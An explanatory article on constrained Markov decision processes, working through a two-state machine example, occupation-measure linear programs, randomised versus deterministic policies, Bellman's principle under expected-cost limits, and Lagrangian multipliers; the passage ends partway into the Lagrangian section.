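# Constrained Markov decision processes: what their convergence guarantees prove when the dynamics are known, and what survives when they are learned

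## What problem does a constrained Markov decision process state?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty, in which a controller tries to maximize reward while keeping one or more costs within set limits. For example, it can describe a phone that should send data quickly using little power, or a factory that should produce a lot without losing too much time to breakdowns. CMDPs have a long history in operations research and control engineering, and they are central to current work on safe reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error and must avoid harm while learning.

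*Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) gave the theory its standard form. The book begins with models that have finitely many states, then extends the results to infinite sets of states and actions. Its last part, on approximation, covers how the best value and the best policy change as the time horizon grows, as the discount factor changes, or as an infinite set of states is cut down to a finite one. Altman assumes that the controller knows the probabilities from the start, and Routledge's table of contents lists no chapter on learning the model from data.

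### The definition

At each time step $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) is in some state $s$ from a finite set $S$, and the controller picks an action $a$ from a finite set $A$. The transition model $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the present state and action. Each step earns a reward $r(s,a)$. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same reward now, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor with $0 \le \gamma < 1$.

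A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. It can use the whole history of the run and can choose at random. A stationary policy chooses actions with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

A CMDP adds cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_m$ and a threshold $d_i$ for each of them. Every policy then has one expected reward and $m$ expected costs:

$$J_r(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_i(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

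The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over the starting state, which has a fixed distribution $\mu$, over the random transitions, and over any random choices in the policy itself. The problem is

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, m.$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ turns a discounted total into a weighted average of the per-step values, because the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to one. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Application to Wireless Communications* (Zadorojniy, 2004) gives three reasons for including it. The totals stay bounded as $\gamma$ approaches 1, they approach the long-run average for stationary policies, and the linear program that solves the problem has the same form in the discounted and long-run average cases. Many papers leave the factor out, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ their thresholds are ten times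 as large for the same requirement. Many also minimise a main cost instead of maximising a reward as in the formula above, which changes only the signs.

Two other versions replace the discounted sum. The finite-horizon version adds up the expected rewards and costs over a fixed number of steps $H$, usually without discounting. The long-run average version averages the expected rewards and costs over all steps as the number of steps goes to infinity.

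### Why the costs stay out of the reward

Altman's reasons for keeping the costs separate, rather than subtracting them from the reward and solving an ordinary MDP, came from telecommunications. Telephone, data and cable television networks once carried one kind of traffic each. Altman, in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*, describes their successors, which carry voice, video and data together, and in which each kind of call has its own requirements on delay, lost data and throughput (the rate of data transfer). Some of these networks offered what amounted to a contract, under which loss and delay would stay within agreed bounds for the whole session as long as the user kept to an agreed sending rate. A threshold can be taken directly from such a contract, so nobody has to decide how many lost packets a millisecond of delay is worth.

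Zadorojniy works through a wireless example in which a transmitter keeps each message in a buffer until the receiver acknowledges it. Sending at high power makes the message more likely to arrive at the first attempt, which reduces the time spent on retransmission, but it drains the battery. The controller picks a power level in each time slot and tries to minimise the average delay while keeping average power below a given level. Power also has a peak limit, which is much easier to handle because the controller can exclude the levels that exceed it. The average limit has to be a constraint on the whole policy, since no single action breaks it.

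In robotics the separate quantity is usually a safety requirement. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) lists lane-keeping for self-driving cars and limits on motor output as examples. A designer might assign a cost of 1 to every step a robot spends too close to a person, and cap the expected total. If the designer put a penalty into the reward instead, they would have to guess its size. Too small a penalty makes it worthwhile for the robot to crowd people whenever the task reward is high enough, and too large a penalty can make standing still the best policy.

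The merged reward also faces a technical objection. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) discusses Richard Sutton's conjecture that, on one reading, a single reward function is enough for any problem we might want an intelligent agent to solve. An MDP with one reward always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but in some CMDPs every optimal policy randomises. Even a perfectly chosen multiplier, the weight on the cost in the merged reward, therefore does not by itself determine the right policy. In a related result, *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that no stationary reward function, meaning one that depends only on the present state and action, can express a wider class of problems that includes CMDPs. Multipliers are still very useful, and a later section covers when they work.

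### A machine that can run fast or slow

A small constructed example, which describes no real machine, makes the definition concrete. A machine has two states, working and broken, and it starts out working. While it works, an operator chooses between two actions at each step:

- "Fast" earns 2 and breaks the machine with probability 0.5.
- "Slow" earns 1 and breaks it with probability 0.1.

A broken machine earns 0, incurs a cost of 1, and works again after one step. The discount factor is 0.9, and the totals are multiplied by $1 - 0.9$. Since the cost is 1 in the broken state and 0 otherwise, $J_c$ is the discounted share of time that the machine spends broken. The threshold is 0.2, so this share may not exceed one fifth.

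Suppose the operator always takes the same action, with breakdown probability $b$. Let $x$ be the discounted share of time working and $y$ the share broken, so that $x + y = 1$. The machine can be broken at a given step only if it was working one step earlier and then broke, and one step of delay costs a factor of 0.9. Hence $y = 0.9\,b\,x$, and so

$$x = \frac{1}{1 + 0.9\,b}, \qquad y = \frac{0.9\,b}{1 + 0.9\,b}.$$

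The always-fast policy has $b = 0.5$, so $x = 1/1.45 = 0.690$. Its reward is $2 \times 0.690 = 1.379$ and its cost is 0.310, which is over the limit. The always-slow policy has $b = 0.1$, so $x = 1/1.09 = 0.917$. Its reward is 0.917 and its cost is 0.083. Under the long-run average version, the costs would be slightly higher, 0.333 and 0.091, because the good starting state would no longer affect them.

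Always-fast earns more than always-slow but exceeds the permitted broken time. Always-slow uses less than half of that time. The best policy lies between them and can be found with the linear program in the next section.

### Feasibility and the Slater gap

A policy is feasible if it meets every threshold, and a CMDP is feasible if at least one such policy exists. An ordinary MDP has no thresholds, so the question does not arise. Whether a CMDP is feasible can depend on where the process starts, as Zadorojniy points out. If the machine starts broken, it incurs the cost immediately, and even the always-slow policy has a cost of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.083 = 0.174$, which is still below the threshold of 0.2. If the threshold were 0.15, a feasible policy would exist for a machine that starts working but not for one that starts broken.

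The Slater gap is the margin by which some policy satisfies every constraint strictly, and the Slater condition requires this margin to be positive. No policy for the machine has a lower cost than always-slow, so the largest possible gap is $0.2 - 0.083 = 0.117$. With this gap, always-slow would stay within the limit even if the true breakdown probability at slow speed were as high as 0.277, nearly three times the assumed value. A feasible problem with a gap of zero may become infeasible after the slightest change in its numbers, which is why so many theorems about CMDPs assume the Slater condition or something like it.

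For a known finite model, linear programming can determine whether a feasible policy exists. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that this question becomes NP-hard if the policy must be deterministic, meaning that an algorithm that was fast on every instance would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast method. The proof starts from the problem of finding a round trip that visits each of $N$ towns exactly once along one-way roads. Towns become states, roads become actions, and every departure from the home town earns 1. A deterministic policy that returns home every $m$ steps has an unnormalised discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma^m)$. Upper and lower bounds require this total to equal $1/(1-\gamma^N)$, which a deterministic policy can achieve only by making the full tour.

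### A limit on an average

The constraint $J_c(\pi) \le d$ bounds an expected value, so a single run can exceed $d$. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a plant that should stay below a maximum temperature. The CMDP assigns a penalty each time the plant overheats and bounds the average penalty over many runs, so the plant may still overheat in any one of them.

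A single run of the machine can exceed the threshold of 0.2. If the machine breaks at each of its first three opportunities, at steps 1, 3 and 5, it has already accumulated a cost of $0.1 \times (0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5) = 0.222$. This happens in one run in a thousand under always-slow and one in eight under always-fast. The constraint on expected cost gives only a rather weak guarantee about single runs. When costs cannot be negative, Markov's inequality implies that a run of a feasible policy reaches $k$ times the threshold with probability at most $1/k$. At most half of the runs can therefore reach 0.4, but even the worst possible run, with a breakdown at every opportunity, accumulates only 0.474.

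Averaging also lets low-cost runs offset high-cost ones. Suppose the operator tosses a fair coin at the start, then runs the machine fast forever on heads and slow forever on tails. The expected cost is $(0.310 + 0.083)/2 = 0.197$, so this policy is feasible, and its reward of 1.148 is well above that of always-slow. But once the coin lands on heads, the expected cost is 0.310. Gan and Mandal (2026) object to this kind of averaging in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. In their example, a robot reaches a narrow passage near people. A low expected risk computed when the robot set out is little use if the risk from the passage onward is high. They require the expected future cost to stay within a limit after every history that can occur, and the coin-toss policy fails that requirement once the coin lands on heads.

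The same averaging can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, on which most of the theory of ordinary MDPs rests. The principle holds that the remainder of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the process has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) gives a case in which the only optimal policy violates the principle because the constraints are on expectations, and notes that constraints on the realised path do not have this problem.

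Stricter formulations put the limit on the run itself. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses a chance constraint,

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \le d\Big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

which allows only a fraction $\delta$ of runs to exceed the threshold. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes the extreme case, in which the total must stay below the threshold with probability 1. For the machine that extreme case has no solution at all. Whatever the operator does, each working step carries a breakdown probability of at least 0.1, so at least one run in a thousand begins with three breakdowns in a row and goes over 0.2. The expectation constraint is popular partly because it remains solvable in situations like this one. Brunke and colleagues nevertheless place it in the weakest of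 their three levels of safety, below constraints that hold with a stated probability and constraints that always hold. Methods that aim at safety within each run come up again with continuous systems.

### Three meanings of "convergence"

Papers on CMDPs prove many convergence theorems, and the word covers three different claims.

An algorithm may converge to a solution of a fixed problem. This means that as it produces one policy after another, the policies' rewards approach the best feasible value and their violations of the thresholds approach zero. A convergence theorem may guarantee this for the last policy or only for an average over all of them.

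A sequence of approximate problems may converge to the true problem, even when no algorithm is involved. For example, one might solve the machine problem for 10 steps, then 100, then 1,000, and ask whether the optimal values approach that of the infinite-horizon problem. *Asymptotic properties of constrained Markov decision processes* (1993) studies this question for growing horizons and for increasingly large finite parts of an infinite state space. The last part of Altman's book covers the same kind of convergence.

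An estimated model may converge to the true model. An operator who does not know that the probability of a breakdown is 0.5 when the machine runs fast can run it fast a hundred times and count the breakdowns. The observed frequency will typically be within about 0.05 of the true probability, and more runs bring it closer. However, the optimal policy for the estimated model does not always come close to the optimal policy for the true one. Altman and Gaitsgory (1993), in *Stability and singular perturbations in constrained Markov decision problems*, give conditions under which the optimal value and policy are stable when the transition probabilities change, and also study singular problems, where that stability fails.

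A theorem about one of these is easy to mistake for a theorem about another. If a model has the wrong breakdown probabilities, an algorithm can still converge to the model's exact solution, but it will have solved the wrong problem.

How much this matters depends on what the controller knows. In Altman's setting it knows the full transition model, which for the machine is the two numbers 0.5 and 0.1. In the sampled setting it sees only what happens when it acts. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) study a learner that starts without knowing the transition probabilities, rewards or costs and has to assume that a feasible policy exists. In *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2023) also aim to keep average costs under chosen thresholds during learning.

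Learning from samples adds a second source of randomness to that of individual runs, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the two separately. Its safety theorem states that, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$ over the randomness of learning, every policy the learner selects meets the expected-cost constraint. The $2\delta$ accounts for unrepresentative data. Even when the data are representative, a particular run may exceed the limit because the constraint applies only to the expected cost.

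Counting stops working when the states are continuous, because a real machine practically never returns to exactly the same temperature and wear. The learner has to fit a function that predicts the next state from the current one, and then rely on it at readings that do not appear in the data. Brunke and colleagues write a robot's dynamics as a part that the engineer knows in advance plus a part that has to be learned from data, such as the effect of a payload whose mass distribution nobody has measured. If the true dynamics lie outside the family of functions that the learner can fit, some error remains however many samples it collects.

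## Why does a known model turn the problem into a linear program?

A linear program maximises a linear function of some unknown numbers, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard software solves such problems reliably, even with many thousands of unknowns. A CMDP does not look like one if the unknowns are the action probabilities of the policy. Suppose the operator of the machine runs it fast with probability $p$ at every working step. The breakdown probability is then $0.1 + 0.4p$, and the reward and cost are

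$$J_r = \frac{1+p}{1.09+0.36\,p}, \qquad J_c = \frac{0.09+0.36\,p}{1.09+0.36\,p}.$$

These are ratios because $p$ affects how often the machine works as well as what it earns while working, so averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not average their costs. An operator who tosses a fair coin at every working step ($p = 0.5$) has a cost of 0.213, above the limit of 0.2, although tossing the coin once at the start and keeping the result is feasible. The problem becomes linear after a change of variables.

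### Occupation measures

The new unknowns are shares of time. The occupation measure of a policy $\pi$ gives the discounted share of time that the process spends in each state-action pair:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t\ge 0} w_t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi\big(\text{state } s \text{ and action } a \text{ at step } t\big), \qquad w_t=(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t.$$

The shares are non-negative and add up to one. They can also be interpreted without discounting, because the discount factor acts like a random stopping time, as Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024) mention in passing in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*. If every run ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, then $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the last step of the run is action $a$ in state $s$.

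Expected reward is the reward of each pair times the share of time spent there, and the same goes for every cost:

$$J_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\rho_\pi(s,a), \qquad J_i(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} c_i(s,a)\,\rho_\pi(s,a).$$

Both are linear in $\rho_\pi$. We still need to describe which shares a policy can produce. For instance, the machine cannot be broken all the time, because a repair takes only one step.

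Consider the total time in a state $s$. Some of it comes from starting there: step 0 has weight $1-\gamma$, and the process is in $s$ at that step with probability $\mu(s)$. At any later step the process must have come from some pair $(s',a')$, which leads to $s$ with probability $P(s\mid s',a')$, and the one-step delay costs a factor $\gamma$. Hence, for every state $s$,

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a').$$

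These are the flow-balance equations. Every occupation measure satisfies them, and the converse holds too. Take any non-negative numbers $\rho$ that satisfy the equations, and define a stationary policy by normalising within each state:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}.$$

If the denominator is zero for a state, the process never visits it, so the policy can choose any action there. Once this policy is fixed, the flow-balance equations become $|S|$ linear equations in the $|S|$ total times per state, and for $\gamma<1$ they have exactly one solution. The times the policy produces solve these equations, so they must agree with $\rho$.

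Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, restate the theorems from Altman's book that build on this. By Theorem 3.2, stationary policies can produce every occupation measure that any policy can produce, so an operator gains nothing in expected reward or expected cost by remembering the machine's whole history. By the same theorem, the set of all occupation measures is the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the occupation measures of deterministic stationary policies. A finite problem has finitely many such policies, so the set is a polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners.

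### The program and its coefficients

Choosing the best policy now means choosing the best point of this polytope that also meets the thresholds:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\rho\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\rho(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a \rho(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a')=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) \quad \text{for every } s,\\
& \sum_{s,a} c_i(s,a)\,\rho(s,a)\le d_i \quad \text{for } i=1,\dots,m.
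\end{aligned}
$$

Theorem 3.3 in Altman's book shows that this program is equivalent to the CMDP. The program has a feasible solution exactly when the CMDP has a feasible policy, and normalising an optimal $\rho$ gives an optimal stationary policy. The program also has a dual, whose unknowns are the values of the states and the Lagrange multipliers of the constraints.

The rewards appear in the program's objective, while the starting distribution and the thresholds appear only on the right-hand side of the constraints. The transition probabilities multiply the unknowns on the left-hand side, so the controller must know $P$ to write down which $\rho$ are possible. An error in $P$ tilts the faces of the feasible region, whereas an error in a threshold shifts one face without tilting it.

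For the machine, let $f$ be the share of time it runs fast, $l$ the share it runs slow, and $y$ the share it is broken. The program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max\quad & 2f+l\\
\text{subject to}\quad & f+l-0.9\,(0.5f+0.9\,l+y)=0.1,\\
& y-0.9\,(0.5f+0.1\,l)=0,\\
& y\le 0.2,\qquad f,\,l,\,y\ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

Running fast earns more but breaks the machine more often, so the operator should use all the permitted broken time. This means $y=0.2$ and $f+l=0.8$. The second equation then gives $0.45f+0.09(0.8-f)=0.2$, so $f=0.356$ and $l=0.444$. The operator therefore runs the machine fast with probability $0.356/0.8=4/9$ whenever it is working. The reward is $2\times0.356+0.444=1.156$ and the cost is 0.2. The only feasible stationary policy that does not randomise is to always run slow, which earns 0.917, so randomising raises the reward by about 26 percent.

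### Why the best policy may need a coin

In an ordinary MDP the best point of the polytope can always be a corner, and a corner is a deterministic policy. A threshold cuts through the polytope and creates new corners on the cut, which usually lie between the old ones. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, note the corresponding fact about performance: in a finite discounted problem, the reward-and-cost vectors of all policies form the convex hull of the vectors of the deterministic stationary ones. For the machine this hull is just a line segment. Eliminating $f$ and $l$ from the flow-balance equations gives

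$$J_r = 0.75+2.028\,J_c,$$

which holds for every policy, however complicated. Always-slow sits at one end of the segment and always-fast at the other. The threshold of 0.2 falls between them, and no deterministic stationary policy is there.

Theorem 3.8 in Altman's book limits how much randomising is needed. With $m$ constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most $m$ randomisations, where each action beyond the first in a state counts as one. The bound holds because a corner of a linear program has at most as many positive unknowns as rows, and this program has $|S|+m$ rows. Every visited state needs at least one action with a positive share, which leaves at most $m$ positive shares for additional actions. (Unvisited states can be left out when counting both rows and unknowns.) A problem with one constraint and a million states therefore has an optimal policy that randomises in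 at most one state, between two actions. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that the bound also holds for countably many states and suitable infinite action sets.

With one constraint, a small change in the threshold often changes only the probability of choosing between two actions. Zadorojniy and Shwartz prove that the same two actions stay optimal over a range of thresholds. If the permitted broken time rose to 0.25, the operator would run the machine fast with probability 0.676 instead of 0.444. The result needs a proof because the optimal solution of a linear program can jump when the data change slightly.

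The operator can also randomise only once, at the start, choosing always-fast with probability 0.516 and always-slow otherwise, and then follow the chosen policy forever. Always-fast spends a share 0.690 of the time running fast, so the mixture's expected share of time running fast is $0.516\times0.690=0.356$. Always-slow spends 0.917 of the time running slow, so the expected share running slow is $0.484\times0.917=0.444$. The mixture has the same occupation measure as the policy that runs fast with probability $4/9$ at each working step, and so the same expected reward and cost. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove a general version for undiscounted total costs in processes that end in an absorbing state. Under mild conditions, a mixture of at most $m+1$ deterministic stationary policies is optimal for a problem with $m$ constraints.

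The two policies still behave very differently within individual runs. Under the repeated coin, the expected future cost is 0.2 every time the machine is working. Under the mixture, it is either 0.310 or 0.083 from the first step on, and the operator knows which. The linear program cannot distinguish the two policies because they have the same occupation measure $\rho$, which does not determine the spread of costs between runs.

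Some policies fall between these extremes and randomise only occasionally. A stationary policy may have to randomise infinitely often in a run, but Feinberg and Shwartz also construct optimal policies for which the number of constraints limits how much they randomise along any run. Some models with continuous states need no randomisation. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau give a new proof that deterministic stationary policies are enough if no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after a transition.

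### The starting state changes the answer

The probability $4/9$ is right for a machine that starts out working. If the machine starts broken, the term 0.1 moves from the first flow-balance equation to the second, which becomes $y=0.1+0.45f+0.09\,l$. Setting $y=0.2$ gives $f=0.078$ and $l=0.722$. The probability of choosing fast falls to 0.097 and the reward to 0.878, because the initial repair uses up half of the permitted broken time.

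Neither policy is optimal from the other starting state. Running fast with probability $4/9$ from a broken start has a cost of $0.1+0.9\times0.2=0.28$, well over the limit. Running fast with probability 0.097 from a working start is feasible but earns only 0.975 instead of 1.156. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, some stationary policy is optimal from every starting state at once.

Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study what happens when the problem has been solved for one starting distribution and the controller then starts from another. A policy that conditions on the observed starting state would work for any starting distribution, but it requires solving a separate problem for every state. Tercan and Ozay derive bounds on the new optimal reward that take less computation. The tightest bound in their tests requires only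 one solved CMDP. It reuses the dual solution, which stays feasible because the starting distribution does not appear in the dual's constraints. Another bound relies on the optimal value being a concave function of the starting distribution, but it requires $|S|+1$ solved CMDPs and was the loosest in the tests. For the machine, the optimal value rises linearly from 0.878 to 1.156 as the probability of a working start goes from 0 to 1.

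### Bellman's principle and the remaining budget

Dependence on the start complicates dynamic programming, the usual method for ordinary MDPs. Dynamic programming computes the best value of each state from the best values of its successors. This relies on Bellman's principle, which can fail in a CMDP because earlier decisions, and even branches that did not happen, use up part of the same expected budget. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) attributes the failure to the state not recording the resource that the constraint limits, which prevents the controller from choosing actions for different states independently.

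Moshe Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* gives the best-known example. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) work through its numbers in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. The expected long-run fraction of time that the process spends in certain bad states may be at most 0.125. From the starting state $x$, the process goes with probability one half to chain 1, a group of states it can never leave, where it earns nothing and spends 0.2 of its time in bad states. Otherwise it goes to a state $y$, where the controller makes the problem's only decision. Action $a$ leads to chain 2, which earns \$10 per step. Action $b$ leads to chain 3, which earns \$20 per step and spends 0.1 of its time in bad states.

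A controller that started at $y$ would choose $b$, since 0.1 is below the limit and the reward is double. A controller that starts at $x$ cannot plan to choose $b$, because the overall share would be $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.1=0.15$, which is above the limit. Its only feasible plan is to take $a$. If it reaches $y$, it must still turn down $b$ because of what might have happened in chain 1, even though chain 1 is no longer possible.

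Chong and colleagues recover a form of the principle by changing the limit along the way. The plan from $x$ meets the limit if $0.5\times0.2+0.5w\le0.125$, where $w$ is the share of bad states after $y$. This means $w$ can be at most 0.05, and with that as the limit at $y$, $a$ is optimal. They prove in general that if a policy satisfies their optimality conditions at the start, it is also optimal at each state it reaches, for a problem with a suitably adjusted limit.

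They rightly doubt that this would satisfy Haviv. He objected that events that can no longer happen should not restrict a decision, and the adjusted limit still depends on those events. The adjustment can also make the limit too loose. If chain 1 contained no bad states and the process reached $y$ only one time in ten, the limit at $y$ would be $0.125/0.1=1.25$. A share of time cannot exceed 1, so the limit would not restrict the controller there at all. The mathematics is correct in both cases, but the constraint on the average may not be what the designer wanted.

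If the expectation constraint is the right one, the controller can restore dynamic programming by including the remaining budget in the state. In the machine example, the machine starts out working with a budget of 0.2. If it breaks, the budget from that moment on becomes 0.28. The broken step uses 0.1, and dividing the remainder by the discount factor gives a budget of $(0.28-0.1)/0.9=0.2$ after the repair. While the machine keeps working, the budget stays at 0.2. The possible budgets after a working step average $0.278\times0.28+0.722\times0.2=0.222$, which, discounted by 0.9, equals the budget of 0.2 before the step. With these budgets, the $4/9$ policy is optimal at every step, including after a breakdown.

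*Constrained Markovian decision processes* (2000) also uses dynamic programming to construct an optimal strategy under limits on expected total losses. However, a budget or an accumulated cost is continuous, and Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024) point out in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that adding such quantities to the state makes tabular methods effectively intractable. The linear program does not need to add them because it treats all states together.

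### Long-run averages

The linear program for long-run averages comes from setting $\gamma=1$ in the flow-balance equations. The starting distribution disappears, and the controller has to add the condition that the shares sum to one, since the equations no longer imply it:

$$\sum_a\rho(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a')\ \text{ for every } s, \qquad \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)=1.$$

The objective and the thresholds do not change. For the machine, $y=0.5f+0.1\,l$ and $y=0.2$ give $f=0.3$ and $l=0.5$. The operator runs the machine fast with probability 0.375 and earns 1.1, whichever state the machine starts in.

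This version needs a recurrence condition, usually that under every stationary policy the chain has a single group of states it keeps returning to, plus possibly some states it eventually leaves for good. The machine satisfies this condition, but Haviv's example does not, and there the program gives the wrong answer. A process that stays in chain 3 forever satisfies the balance equations, has a bad-state share of 0.1, and earns \$20 per step, so the program would report an optimal value of at least 20. But from $x$, half of all runs end in chain 1 whatever the policy, and the only feasible policy earns an average of \$5. The equations don't account for this because they don't include the starting distribution. This problem cannot arise in the discounted program, because the term $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$ ties every solution to the starting distribution.

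### Insisting on a deterministic policy

Randomised policies are unsuitable for some applications. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (Feinberg, 2000) uses the round-trip problem described earlier to show that ruling out randomisation makes the problem NP-hard.

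The difficulty comes from requiring one action per state, not from the linear equations. *A non-standard branch and bound method for the Hamiltonian cycle problem* describes a result for a version of the program built from a road map: a feasible solution represents a full round trip exactly when it uses a single action in each state. Linear programming finds a feasible solution quickly. But a weighted average of two deterministic solutions usually uses two actions in some state, so requiring a single action makes the set of permitted solutions non-convex.

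McMahan showed that good approximations are nevertheless within reach for a finite horizon $H$ and one constraint. His algorithm reverses the problem and looks for the cheapest policy that earns at least a given reward. It adds to each state a "value demand" $v$, the reward still to be earned. When the controller takes action $a$, it also promises a demand $v_{s'}$ for each possible next state, and the promises have to cover the present demand:

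$$r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{s'}\ge v.$$

With the demands in the state, dynamic programming works again. There are far too many possible demands, so the algorithm rounds them down to a grid with spacing $\epsilon/(H(|S|+1)+1)$. Rounding down makes demands easier to meet, so it never increases the cost. The resulting policy stays within the budget and earns at most $\epsilon$ less than the best deterministic policy.

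The running time grows like $H^7|S|^5|A|\,r_{\max}^3/\epsilon^3$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. This is polynomial, which settles a question that had been open for nearly 25 years, but at a horizon of 10 the factor $H^7$ alone is ten million. With two constraints, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard.

McMahan's policies may depend on the history, which can bring a deterministic policy close to the randomised optimum. For the machine, the deterministic rule "run fast during the first six steps and slow ever after" has a cost of 0.193 and earns 1.142, compared with 1.156 for the randomised optimum and 0.917 for the best feasible stationary deterministic policy. Chang (2023), in *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality*, considers only stationary deterministic policies, with a fixed starting state, and approximates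 the solution using an equation that links a CMDP to smaller ones derived from it.

### Solving large programs

If randomising is acceptable, the remaining obstacle is the size of the linear program. The discounted program has $|S|\times|A|$ unknowns and $|S|+m$ rows, so 5,000 states, 10 actions and 10 constraints give 50,000 unknowns and 5,010 rows. If each action can lead to half of all states, the transition probabilities contribute 125 million nonzero coefficients.

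Grontas and colleagues split the problem into two sets instead of giving it all to a general solver. The set $\mathcal{D}$ contains the occupation measures that the dynamics allow, and $\mathcal{C}$ contains the points that meet the constraints. Their method alternates between the two, updating a reference point $w$ in each round. It first solves an unconstrained MDP with an added penalty for moving away from $w$, which gives a point $d$ in $\mathcal{D}$. It then reflects $w$ through $d$, finds the point $z$ in $\mathcal{C}$ nearest the reflection, and shifts $w$ by $z-d$. When $d=z$, $d$ satisfies both the dynamics and the constraints. The penalty does not change the final answer, so the method solves the original problem rather than a smoothed version of it.

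They prove last-iterate convergence for feasible problems, meaning that the final occupation measure approaches an optimal one without averaging over earlier rounds. The proof requires the inner MDP to be solved exactly, or with errors whose sum is finite. In practice they run only two inner steps per round and report about the same behavior, though the theorem does not cover this case.

They compared the method with Gurobi, a commercial solver, and with a primal-dual method, which adjusts weights on the constraints. The test problems were random, with 10 actions and 10 linear constraints. The times are in seconds, averaged over ten runs on a laptop.

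| States | Share of states reachable in one step | Grontas and colleagues | Gurobi | Primal-dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 5,000 | 5% | 11.89 | 71.98 | 88.37 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 10.58 | 756.65 | 86.28 |

The general solver is faster on small problems, and it gives better answers on all the larger ones, typically by 1 to 5 percent. The splitting method is worth using when the problem is large, the transitions are dense and moderate accuracy is enough.

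When no feasible policy exists, the shifts in $w$ converge to a fixed nonzero vector, the smallest translation of the constraint set that would make the problem feasible. With linear constraints, the policy converges to an optimum of that relaxed problem. In one test, an agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid with 45 obstacles, and the permitted collision probability was too low for any route to the goal. The method returned a policy that mostly avoided the obstacles but headed for the goal if the agent ended up near it.

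## When can constraints be replaced by prices?

A designer can charge for a cost instead of limiting it. Each unit of cost $i$ then reduces the reward by a price $\lambda_i \ge 0$, called its multiplier, and the controller incurs the cost whenever the extra reward outweighs the charge. The robot example in the first section showed that such a price is hard to guess, but when the model is known, the dual of the linear program gives the right multipliers. These give the exact optimal value, but they often fail to single out an optimal policy.

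### The Lagrangian

The Lagrangian of a CMDP is the reward minus the price of any excess over the thresholds:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i\big(J_i(\pi)-d_i\big).$$

A policy that stays below a threshold receives a credit at the same price. For fixed multipliers, the terms $\lambda_i d_i$ are the same for every policy, so maximising $L$ means solving an ordinary MDP with the reward

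$$r_\lambda(s,a)=r(s,a)-\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i\,c_i(s,a).$$

Bellman's principle therefore holds for this priced MDP, and some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) attribute the popularity of multiplier methods to this property, which lets them replace linear programs with a sequence of ordinary MDPs that dynamic programming solves efficiently.

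For the machine, the price applies to broken time. The two deterministic policies have

$$L(\text{fast},\lambda)=1.3793-0.1103\,\lambda,\qquad L(\text{slow},\lambda)=0.9174+0.1174\,\lambda.$$

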